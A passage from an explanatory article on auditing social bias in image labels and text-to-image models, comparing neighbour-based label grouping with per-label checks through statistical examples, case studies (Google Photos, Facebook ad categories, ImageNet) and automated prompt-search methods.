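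| Pictures shown | Correct conclusions | Average pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the conclusions were correct. Domino clearly helped compared with random errors, but the difference between PlaneSpot and random errors could be due to chance. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the conclusions were wrong.

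How well a set fitted its description was almost unrelated to whether the conclusion was right. Across the two algorithms, 61% of all conclusions were correct, compared with 60% of those where at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted.

Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms tend to select pictures with errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all stop signs and the same share of stop signs in snow. Among 100 snowy pictures, it misses 30, and an algorithm that searches for similar errors might return 20 of those. The user sees 20 snowy pictures, all of them misses, and wrongly concludes that the model does worse in snow. A label map filtered by skew can mislead an auditor in the same way.

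Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three people looked at each of the 40 sets from the two algorithms. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the sets, and each gave a different description for 30%. If auditors disagree as much about clusters of labels, they will measure different families, so it would help to have two or three people name a cluster independently before anyone measures it.

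These error rates do not carry over directly to labels, because the participants could not test their ideas. One said that retrieving more pictures would have helped to show how good a description was. An auditor of labels can run a similar check with little effort by looking up the gaps of other labels that fit the description. The results therefore matter mainly for auditors who skip this step.

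### Google Photos and "gorilla"

In two well-known cases, companies treated a problem with one label as a problem with related labels too. People seem to have chosen these groups by hand, without label embeddings. The cases show what happens when a group is too wide or too narrow, but they are not evidence that using embeddings would produce better groups.

In 2015, the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled a photo of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". According to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), Google apologised and removed the label from the app. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, said the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs. If so, "dog" was a related label with a similar error but no racial skew.

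The removal lasted. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* cites a 2018 Wired report that Google had stopped returning the label, even for pictures of gorillas. The New York Times ran another test in 2023. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the app still found no gorillas, and searches for baboons and orangutans also failed. Apple's photo app had similar gaps.

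A block this wide stops people from finding their own pictures of apes and monkeys. It may still be a reasonable choice, because few people search for baboons, and applying such a label to a Black person even once would be deeply offensive. When misapplying a label is so much worse than withholding it, a company might sensibly block related labels without proof that each has the problem. But the block doesn't show whether the model would misapply "baboon", and it doesn't make the model better at recognising people.

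The group was also too narrow, since AlgorithmWatch found that systems from Apple and Google still applied the broader label "Animal" to Black people. An auditor could miss "Animal" by checking only the labels closest to "gorilla", such as other apes, but would soon reach it by going up a taxonomy.

Other harmful labels differ too much in meaning from the original label for any search by meaning to find them. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch reported that Google's image labelling had assigned "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer. "Gun" and "gorilla" have little in common except that both can reflect racist stereotypes. To find such labels, an auditor has to rank all labels by skew or start from a list of known stereotypes.

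The results of these tests may not hold for the current app, because Google has since combined its classic photo search with Ask Photos, which uses Gemini models to answer complex queries.

### Facebook's advertising categories

Facebook infers its users' interests and lets advertisers target people by interest. These interest categories are labels for people instead of pictures. In the five weeks before the 2022 US midterm elections, political advertisers alone used over 19,000 different interests, demographics and behaviours.

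Facebook has removed sensitive ad-targeting categories several times. In 2018 it announced that it would cut more than 5,000 options, most of them for excluding people from an audience. Digiday reported that ad buyers saw workarounds (*Facebook moves to cut 5,000 targeting options but ad buyers see workarounds*). In 2020 Facebook dropped categories such as "African-American multicultural affinity".

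A year later, The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) showed that advertisers were using substitutes. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, pays a panel of Facebook users to share what appears in their feeds. Its reporters searched this data for ads aimed at people interested in "African-American culture", "Asian Culture" or "Latino culture", and noted which other categories the advertisers used. Those for Black audiences included "BET Awards", "Gospel music" and "Historically black colleges and universities". This method finds related labels by how often advertisers use them together, so the labels don't need similar names. The reporters found no ads that appeared to break civil rights laws.

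Facebook then announced that it would remove a broader set of ad-targeting options, covering health, race or ethnicity, political affiliation, religion and sexual orientation. The removal took effect on 19 January 2022, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Facebook Announces Removal of Targeting Options Related to Sensitive Topics*. Before the change, reporters for The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) collected sensitive categories and other categories that Facebook's tools suggested to advertisers who entered the sensitive ones. They used Facebook's audience estimates to calculate how much the audiences overlapped, then checked at the end of January which categories remained.

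| Removed | Still available | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BET (a Black entertainment channel) | BET Hip Hop Awards | 99% |
| Fox News Channel | Judge Jeanine Piro (a Fox presenter) | 86% of Piro's audience also had Fox News Channel |
| Gay pride | RuPaul's Drag Race | more than 13 million people |
| Tea Party Patriots | Tea party | not given |
| Diabetes mellitus awareness | Sugar substitute | not given |

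A simple text search for "tea party" or "BET" would have found two of these five substitutes. Finding others requires knowing facts such as where Jeanine Pirro works. "Sugar substitute" is related to diabetes but doesn't mean anything similar, so a search with a strict similarity threshold would probably miss it. Labels that are related but not similar can be a nuisance in a picture audit, but an auditor looking for substitutes needs to find them.

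Overlap figures also have to be read against the size of each category. Suppose Piro's category had 1 million people and Fox News Channel had 20 million. An overlap of 86% of Piro's audience would be 860,000 people, or only 4.3% of the Fox audience. If an advertiser targeted Piro's category, most of the people reached would be Fox viewers, but they would be a small share of all Fox viewers. If 90% of all users had an interest in "Music", about 90% of almost any audience would have it too, and an advertiser could learn very little about anyone from that category. As with neighbours of a skewed label, the overlap has to be compared with the share expected by chance.

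The Markup found that companies were using the remaining categories. The medical device maker Medtronic had advertised an insulin pen to people interested in "Sugar substitute". Facebook had also promoted its own groups using "Vibe (magazine)", a substitute for the removed categories for Black audiences. When The Markup asked about several examples, including "RuPaul's Drag Race" and "Judge Jeanine Piro", Facebook removed them. It described the removals as an ongoing process and declined to explain how it decides which categories are sensitive.

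Removing more categories also has drawbacks. SMASH Labs, a medical research group, recruits gay and bisexual men for studies through Facebook. After Facebook removed the "LGBT culture" category, the group switched to pop culture categories such as "RuPaul's Drag Race". Recruitment held steady, but a consultant for the group complained that the change had made the work more complicated without achieving anything. Facebook later removed "RuPaul's Drag Race" too. Climate activists also complained that it was harder to reach relevant audiences.

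Banning more labels may not be the answer, because the same label can have both harmful and harmless uses. When Facebook removed "Hispanic culture", "Spanish language" stayed available, and Starbucks used it with other categories to advertise a pistachio latte. The same category could help a Spanish-language newspaper find readers, or exclude people from a housing ad, where US law prohibits racial discrimination. Facebook has sometimes restricted categories by use instead. After ProPublica reporters bought housing ads in 2016 that excluded certain ethnic groups, Facebook removed its "ethnic affinity" categories only for certain types of ads. This kind of restriction still depends on finding the substitute labels, but it does less damage when the list includes a harmless one.

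## Comparison with checking labels one at a time

An auditor could avoid choosing groups altogether by checking every label separately. Whether this is practical depends mostly on what each extra check costs.

### Cheap scores and costly measurements

An nPMI gap takes very little work to compute. Once a model has labelled a collection, a computer can score all 20,000 labels from the same counts, and, as Aka and colleagues point out, nobody has to annotate the images first. Since the auditor already has every neighbour's gap, searching through neighbours saves only the time people spend judging which skews are harmful. If 1,000 labels have large gaps and a person needs a minute for each, judging them takes about 17 hours. Judging the same labels in 100 groups, at three minutes per group, takes five hours.

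Measuring every label takes a lot of work when each one needs new data. To measure gender skew in Stable Diffusion, Girrbach and colleagues aimed for 742,000 usable images, 100 per category from each of two models, across 3,710 categories. For each category and model, they kept generating until they had 100 usable images or had made 500, so they may have generated as many as 3.7 million in total. An auditor who measured only 400 of these categories would save almost 90% of the work.

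In the same study, measuring a category's skew in the training data required only counting captions, but the researchers first had to label the gender of nearly 200 million people. The relevant work here is checking one more label after such preparation.

An auditor can also use fewer images for the separate checks. Suppose the auditor generates 20 usable images per category instead of 100, and follows up only the categories with at least 18 images of men. A category with an even split would pass about once in 5,000 times, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected among 3,710 categories. A category that produces 90% men would pass about 68% of the time, but one that produces 70% men would pass only 4% of the time. This screening needs a fifth as many images as the full measurement and finds many of the strongest skews. The auditor can then check the neighbours of the skewed categories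 for skews that the screening missed.

### A budget of 400 checks

Suppose that 400 of 20,000 labels (2%) have a problematic skew, and an auditor has the resources for only 400 checks. The auditor already knows 50 of the skewed labels. These seed labels have 400 other labels among their nearest neighbours, and 30% of those share the skew.

| Use of the budget | Skewed labels found | Labels wrongly flagged |
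|---|---|---|
| Check 400 random labels | about 8 | 0 |
| Check the 400 neighbours | 120 | 0 |
| Flag the 400 neighbours without checking | 120 | 280 |

Checking the neighbours finds 15 times as many skewed labels as checking random ones, but still leaves 230 undiscovered.

The advantage is smaller if the auditor has to find the seeds first. Finding 50 of them at random would take about 2,500 checks. Checking their 400 neighbours would bring the total to 2,900 checks and 170 skewed labels. The same number of random checks would find about 58, so the search would be about three times as productive, rather than 15 times. If the seeds come from users' complaints or a quick screening, the auditor avoids most of the 2,500 extra checks.

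Random checking is also a weak baseline when every label has a score, because the auditor can instead sort the labels by skew and read down the list. One participant in the user study by Bäuerle and colleagues, whose team had to decide which labels needed human raters, described this approach: "I probably just go through the top couple hundred items." In the example, if 45% of the top 400 labels have a problematic skew, the auditor finds 180 by reading the sorted list, more than the 120 found among the neighbours.

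The sorted list yields fewer problematic labels further down. If 60 of the first 100 labels are problematic, then 45 of the next 100, then 30, then 15, the auditor should switch to the neighbours after about 300 labels. However, many neighbours with large gaps will already have appeared near the top of the list, so probably fewer than 30% of the remaining neighbours will have the skew. The neighbours mainly add labels that the list ranks too low, either because they have few pictures or because the chosen measure favours common labels.

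### Labels with few pictures

Some labels have too few pictures for a separate check to be conclusive. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of pictures of men and women, and one label appears with 12 men and 4 women. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is 1.10. The approximate standard error, calculated as for the PMI gaps earlier, is √(1/12 + 1/4), or 0.58. Dividing 1.10 by 0.58 gives z, the number of standard errors between the result and zero. Here z is about 1.9, just below the usual threshold of 1.96.

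If ten similar labels each have these counts, all from different pictures, pooling them gives 120 pictures with men and 40 with women. The log ratio is still 1.10, but the standard error falls to 0.18 and z rises to about 6.0. The group clearly leans towards men, although none of its labels passes the test alone.

Pooling can also hide a label with the opposite skew. If the tenth label appears with 4 men and 12 women, the pooled totals are 112 men and 48 women. The log ratio is 0.85 and z is 4.9, so the group still seems to lean strongly towards men.

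One common label can outweigh all the others. If one label appears with 1,200 men and 400 women, and nine rare ones each appear with 4 men and 12 women, the totals are 1,236 men and 508 women. The pooled result leans towards men with a z of almost 17, even though nine of the ten labels lean towards women.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between measuring each label alone and giving the whole group one result. It moves each label's log ratio towards the group average, and moves labels with few pictures further:

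estimate = w × own log ratio + (1 − w) × group average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the label's standard error, and τ measures how much the labels' true skews differ from one another. If the labels differ a lot or a label has many pictures, w is close to 1 and the label's estimate stays close to its own result.

In the group with nine labels at 12 to 4 and one at 4 to 12, the average log ratio is 0.88 and the variance of the ten log ratios is 0.48. Small counts alone would produce a variance of about 0.33, the square of the standard error. That leaves 0.15 for real differences, so w is 0.15 / 0.48, or about 0.31.

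| Label | Men : women | Own log ratio | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 12 : 4 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| The tenth | 4 : 12 | −1.10 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| The tenth, with more pictures | 40 : 120 | −1.10 | −0.05 | −0.74 |

The last row keeps the group average and τ unchanged for simplicity. With 16 pictures, partial pooling estimates a slight lean towards men for the tenth label, although its own pictures lean towards women. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.32, so the auditor should treat the direction as unknown and collect more pictures. With 160 pictures, partial pooling clearly estimates a lean towards women. Full pooling would now suggest that the group has almost no skew, which is wrong for all ten labels.

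Partial pooling depends on putting each label in the right group. If "boxer" means the dog breed but the auditor has grouped it with fighting sports, its estimate will move towards theirs for no good reason. This problem is worst for rare labels, because the group influences their estimates most.

### False alarms among thousands of tests

At the usual 5% significance level, a test wrongly flags about one in 20 unskewed labels. If none of 20,000 labels were skewed, testing each one would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If 400 were skewed and the test detected 80% of them, it would produce about 320 correct findings and 980 false ones, so about three quarters of the findings would be wrong.

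The problem mainly affects rare labels. A label with 50,500 pictures of men and 49,500 of women has a z of 3.2 but a log ratio of only 0.02, so its skew is probably real but almost certainly too small to matter. For common labels, a minimum gap is therefore more useful than a significance test.

The simplest remedy for false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This limits the probability of one or more false alarms to 5%. With 20,000 labels, z must exceed about 4.7, so a label that appears three times as often with men as with women needs about 100 pictures to pass. *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016) warns that this kind of control can be too strict when there are many tests, and instead recommends controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of findings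 that are false.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Swinger and colleagues used for their name associations, controls the FDR. It sorts the labels from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the label had no skew. It then accepts the first k labels, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most 5% × k / 20,000. If 300 labels pass, the cutoff is 0.00075, which corresponds to a z of about 3.4 and is much easier to reach than 4.7. The auditor can expect at most about 15 of the 300 findings to be false.

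These corrections ignore similarity between labels. *A Conformalized Empirical Bayes Method for Multiple Testing with Side Information* (2025) describes methods that use additional information, such as groups, hierarchies or the order of tests in time and space. These methods share the idea that the same evidence should count for more where real effects are common.

Suppose a label's counts are ten times as likely if the label is skewed as if it is not. If 2% of all labels are skewed, the counts raise the odds that this label is skewed from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of 17%. If 30% of the labels in its neighbourhood are skewed, the same counts raise the odds from 30:70 to 300:70, a probability of 81%.

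Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Controlling False Discovery in Arbitrarily Structured Hypothesis Spaces via Reproducing Kernels*, estimate such starting probabilities as a smooth function over the space of tests. Where nearby tests provide little information, the estimate falls back to the overall average. They prove that two rules for accepting findings control the FDR, under assumptions about the p-values. Their method can also estimate the probability for tests that nobody has run, which could help an auditor decide which labels to measure next. They evaluated it on data such as particle physics measurements and gene activity, so its benefit for labels is untested.

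Using neighbours this way means that a skewed label surrounded by unskewed ones needs stronger evidence to confirm than it would if its neighbours were ignored. An auditor particularly worried about isolated errors might prefer a method that treats all labels alike.

### Testing groups before labels

An auditor can also reduce false alarms by testing groups of labels first. An auditor who sorts the 20,000 labels into 500 clusters and tests each cluster at the 5% level should expect at most 25 false alarms instead of 1,000. Hierarchical testing then continues only within the clusters where the test finds bias.

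*Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) describes a version that goes down a tree from larger to smaller groups and stops wherever a group fails. At each level, it applies a Bonferroni correction, weighted by group size if the groups differ in size. With 500 clusters of equal size, each needs a p-value below 0.0001, but a single label at the bottom still needs one below 0.0000025, so confirming a single label is no easier than before. However, the auditor can report a skewed cluster even when none of its labels passes alone.

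*Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017) also tests a set of hypotheses only after selecting their parent hypothesis, but it controls error rates at each level of the tree, so an auditor who cares only about clusters and individual labels could ignore errors at the levels in between.

All these methods need a suitable test for the groups. Suppose a cluster has five labels at 12 to 4 and five at 4 to 12. The pooled counts are 80 and 80, so a test of the average finds nothing, and the auditor never looks at the ten labels. If the test adds up the squared z values instead, opposite skews don't cancel out. Each squared value is about 3.6, for a total of 36, when chance alone would give about 10. This test easily flags the cluster, but the result shows only that at least some of its labels are skewed. The auditor still has to find out which ones and in which direction.

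### Why twelve similar labels are not twelve pieces of evidence

Similar labels often share photographs, so their results are not independent, and agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, if the results for 12 fighting labels in a collection were independent and each label were equally likely to lean either way, all 12 would lean towards men only once in 4,096 times. That calculation does not apply when the labels share photographs.

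The intraclass correlation measures how strongly results within a group vary together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. When averaging n results with an intraclass correlation of r, the effective number of independent results is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 12 labels and a correlation of 0.4, this is 12 / 5.4, or about 2.2. The agreement of all 12 is then roughly as surprising as two coins both landing heads.

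Adding more labels from the same group hardly helps. With 100 labels, the effective number is still only 2.5. The auditor would learn more from new photographs or from separate groups of labels.

The same correction affects pooling. The z of 6.0 for ten labels is based on the assumption that they share no pictures. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the ten labels count as about 2.2 independent labels, and z falls to 2.8. If all ten labels apply to the same 16 pictures, pooling leaves z at 1.9. Counting each picture once, however many of the labels it has, removes the part of the problem that comes from shared pictures.

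### Checking every "person" category in ImageNet

In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) individually checked all 2,832 categories in the "person" branch of ImageNet, such as "philanthropist" and "basketball player". The branch contained about 8% of the dataset's images.

Yang and colleagues first had twelve graduate students mark a category as unsafe if its name was offensive, or if applying it to the wrong person could cause offence, as with religion or sexual orientation. The students found 1,593 unsafe categories. Crowd workers then rated how easy it was to picture each of the other 1,239, averaging 8.8 ratings per category. Only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5, and Yang and colleagues recommended training image models on these alone.

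To measure skew, the researchers used the 139 remaining categories with at least 100 images. Workers labelled the gender, skin colour and age of the people in 100 images from each category, which took 109,545 judgments, or almost 800 per category. At this rate, all 2,832 categories would have required about 2.2 million judgments, and 20,000 categories about 16 million. The researchers avoided most of this work by removing unsuitable categories first.

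Reading every label catches distinctions that a search through neighbours could miss. The students' instructions gave the example of "lightweight", which can mean an unimportant person or a wrestler in a low weight class. Only the first meaning is unsafe, and an embedding of the name alone would not separate the two meanings.

Measuring labels separately also revealed a skew that came mostly from images of one person. On average, workers marked people with dark skin in 6.2% of a category's images, but in 66% for "rapper" and 52% for "first lady". Most of the "first lady" images showed Michelle Obama, who was First Lady when researchers built ImageNet, so there is little reason to expect the same skew in similar labels, such as those for other political figures.

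Grouping could not have helped much with the unsafe labels, because 56% of the categories were unsafe. Even a perfect search, in which every neighbour was unsafe, would have found them only 1.8 times as fast as random checking. When only 2% of labels have a problem, grouping could find them up to 50 times as fast.

Yang and colleagues used ImageNet's taxonomy to choose the "person" branch and reviewed every label in it. They left the other branches for later because they expected fewer problems there, although people also appear in pictures of pets, household objects and sports. An auditor looking for skews like that of "boxing" would have to include those branches.

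### Searching adaptively

Unlike a fixed list of neighbours, active search uses what the auditor learns along the way. It is a method for finding as many examples of a rare kind as possible within a limited number of checks. After each round, a model uses all the results so far to predict which unchecked examples are most likely to be of that kind, and the next round starts with those.

The earlier budget example shows the possible gain. If 20 of the 50 seeds belong to families in which 75% of neighbours share the skew, and none of the other 30 seeds' neighbours share it, an auditor who checks eight neighbours of every seed finds 120 skewed labels, as before. An auditor who first checks two neighbours per seed finds about 30 skewed labels in 100 checks and learns which seeds to continue with, missing only the one or two families where both neighbours lack the skew. If half of the next 300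 neighbours checked in the remaining skewed families are skewed, the auditor finds another 150, for a total of 180.

In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) tested a version that considers only the nearest neighbours of examples it has already checked. Each newly checked example adds its neighbours to the candidates. They searched collections of up to 10 billion images for 611 rare concepts, each of which appeared in at most about one in 500 training images. The restricted search found nearly as many of the right images as a search of the whole collection, and needed up to 1,000 times less computation to choose candidates.

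That saving matters little for 20,000 labels, since a computer can score them all in moments. The more relevant result is that following neighbours missed few of the pictures that a full search found. But these were pictures of the same thing, such as harbour seals, which look alike. An audit would have to test whether labels with the same skew are as easy to reach from one another.

Their mathematical analysis of a simplified case also suggests choosing varied seeds. The search can move only a short distance at each step, so it takes longer if the seeds are too similar or are far from the boundary between positive and negative examples. An auditor with five seeds from different topics would probably learn more than one whose five seeds are all fighting sports.

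### Searching for prompts

Image generators accept any text, so nobody can list all the inputs to check. Two recent methods search for skewed prompts automatically, without starting from a fixed set of labels.

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas et al., 2026) introduces Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS). A language model writes a prompt that should not mention gender or race. As the model adds words, small classifiers use the image generator's internal activity to estimate, for example, how likely the picture is to show a man. The search keeps naturally worded versions that produce a strong skew.

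They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that other researchers had modified to reduce bias. For each method, they started with 100 prompts, removed those that revealed the gender, and generated ten images for each of the rest. The table gives the share of images that showed men.

| Prompts written by | Original model | Fine-tuned version | Version corrected during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
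| Language model alone | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to add a subtle bias | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| BGPS | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The 95% confidence intervals are mostly about five percentage points either way. BGPS clearly did better on the version corrected during generation. On the fine-tuned version, it was hardly better than asking the language model for subtly biased prompts.

A label's skew can also change considerably with the words around it, and neither checking bare labels one at a time nor looking up their neighbours would reveal this. When the language model alone completed prompts about a doctor, 67% of the images showed men. BGPS found additions that raised this to 82%, and others that produced 78% women.

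BGPS needs access to the generator's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outside auditors. The stronger search also produced more prompts that revealed the intended gender. For the original model, Plitsis and colleagues had to remove 17% of the prompts meant to produce men.

The other method is more like a search through neighbours. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates and varies them. Each round has 15 prompts with 15 images each. The algorithm keeps the five most biased prompts, asks a language model for two variations of each, and adds five random prompts. A variation can move to a related concept, for example from "doctor" to "nurse" or "dentist".

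Its score measures whether the images cover the different ways a prompt can be read. For "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes 15 more specific versions, including a female doctor and a doctor in an emergency room. The prompt counts as biased if several of these versions have no matching image.

Cohen and colleagues ran the search for 25 rounds, which requires 5,625 images, and compared it with generating 15 new random prompts in every round. The search consistently found more biased prompts, which suggests that checking variations of a biased prompt works better than checking random prompts. This gives some support for following neighbours, but the score covers any lack of variety, such as a dog that always plays on grass, so two related prompts can both score high without leaning towards the same gender.

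Different mixtures of variations and random prompts gave broadly similar results. For FLUX.1 Schnell, one of the four image models tested, the best result came from using no random prompts after the first round. People mostly agreed with the score. A majority judged the mined prompt to be less biased in only four of 40 comparisons with random prompts.

Both methods are good at finding extreme cases, but they don't measure how common such cases are. A search that finds 100 skewed prompts doesn't estimate what share of ordinary prompts have the same problem. But it can give an audit seeds that nobody had thought of.

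### A combined procedure

An auditor can use similarity to decide which labels to check first and still judge every label by its own pictures.

1. Calculate a cheap score for every label if possible, even a rough one. If each label needs new images, 20 per label may be enough for a first screening.
2. Measure the highest-scoring labels fully and use those with a confirmed skew as seeds. Add seeds from complaints or automated searches.
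3. Check two or three neighbours of each seed, then continue where they share the skew.
4. Set aside part of the budget for labels chosen at random from the whole set.
5. Record each label's own counts, gap and standard error. Give any pooled estimate separately.
6. Correct for all the tests, including those that found no skew, and use new pictures to confirm labels that the auditor selected for their large gaps.

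With this procedure, a poor embedding wastes checks but does not by itself cause the auditor to flag the wrong labels. If a label has too few pictures, the auditor can record it as undecided and use the partially pooled estimate to judge how urgently to collect more.

Checking random labels gives the auditor a chance to find isolated skewed labels and a rough estimate of how many skewed labels exist. If 8 of 400 random labels are skewed, the true share is probably between 0.9% and 3.9%, or about 170 to 790 of 20,000 labels. An auditor who has found 170 skewed labels may therefore have found anywhere from fewer than a quarter of them to nearly all.

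The auditor can also use the results to decide when to stop checking a family. If only one of the last 20 neighbours was skewed, compared with four of the last 20 labels from the sorted list, the next labels to check should come from the list. Samples of 20 are noisy, so it makes sense to return to the family later if a new seed turns up nearby.
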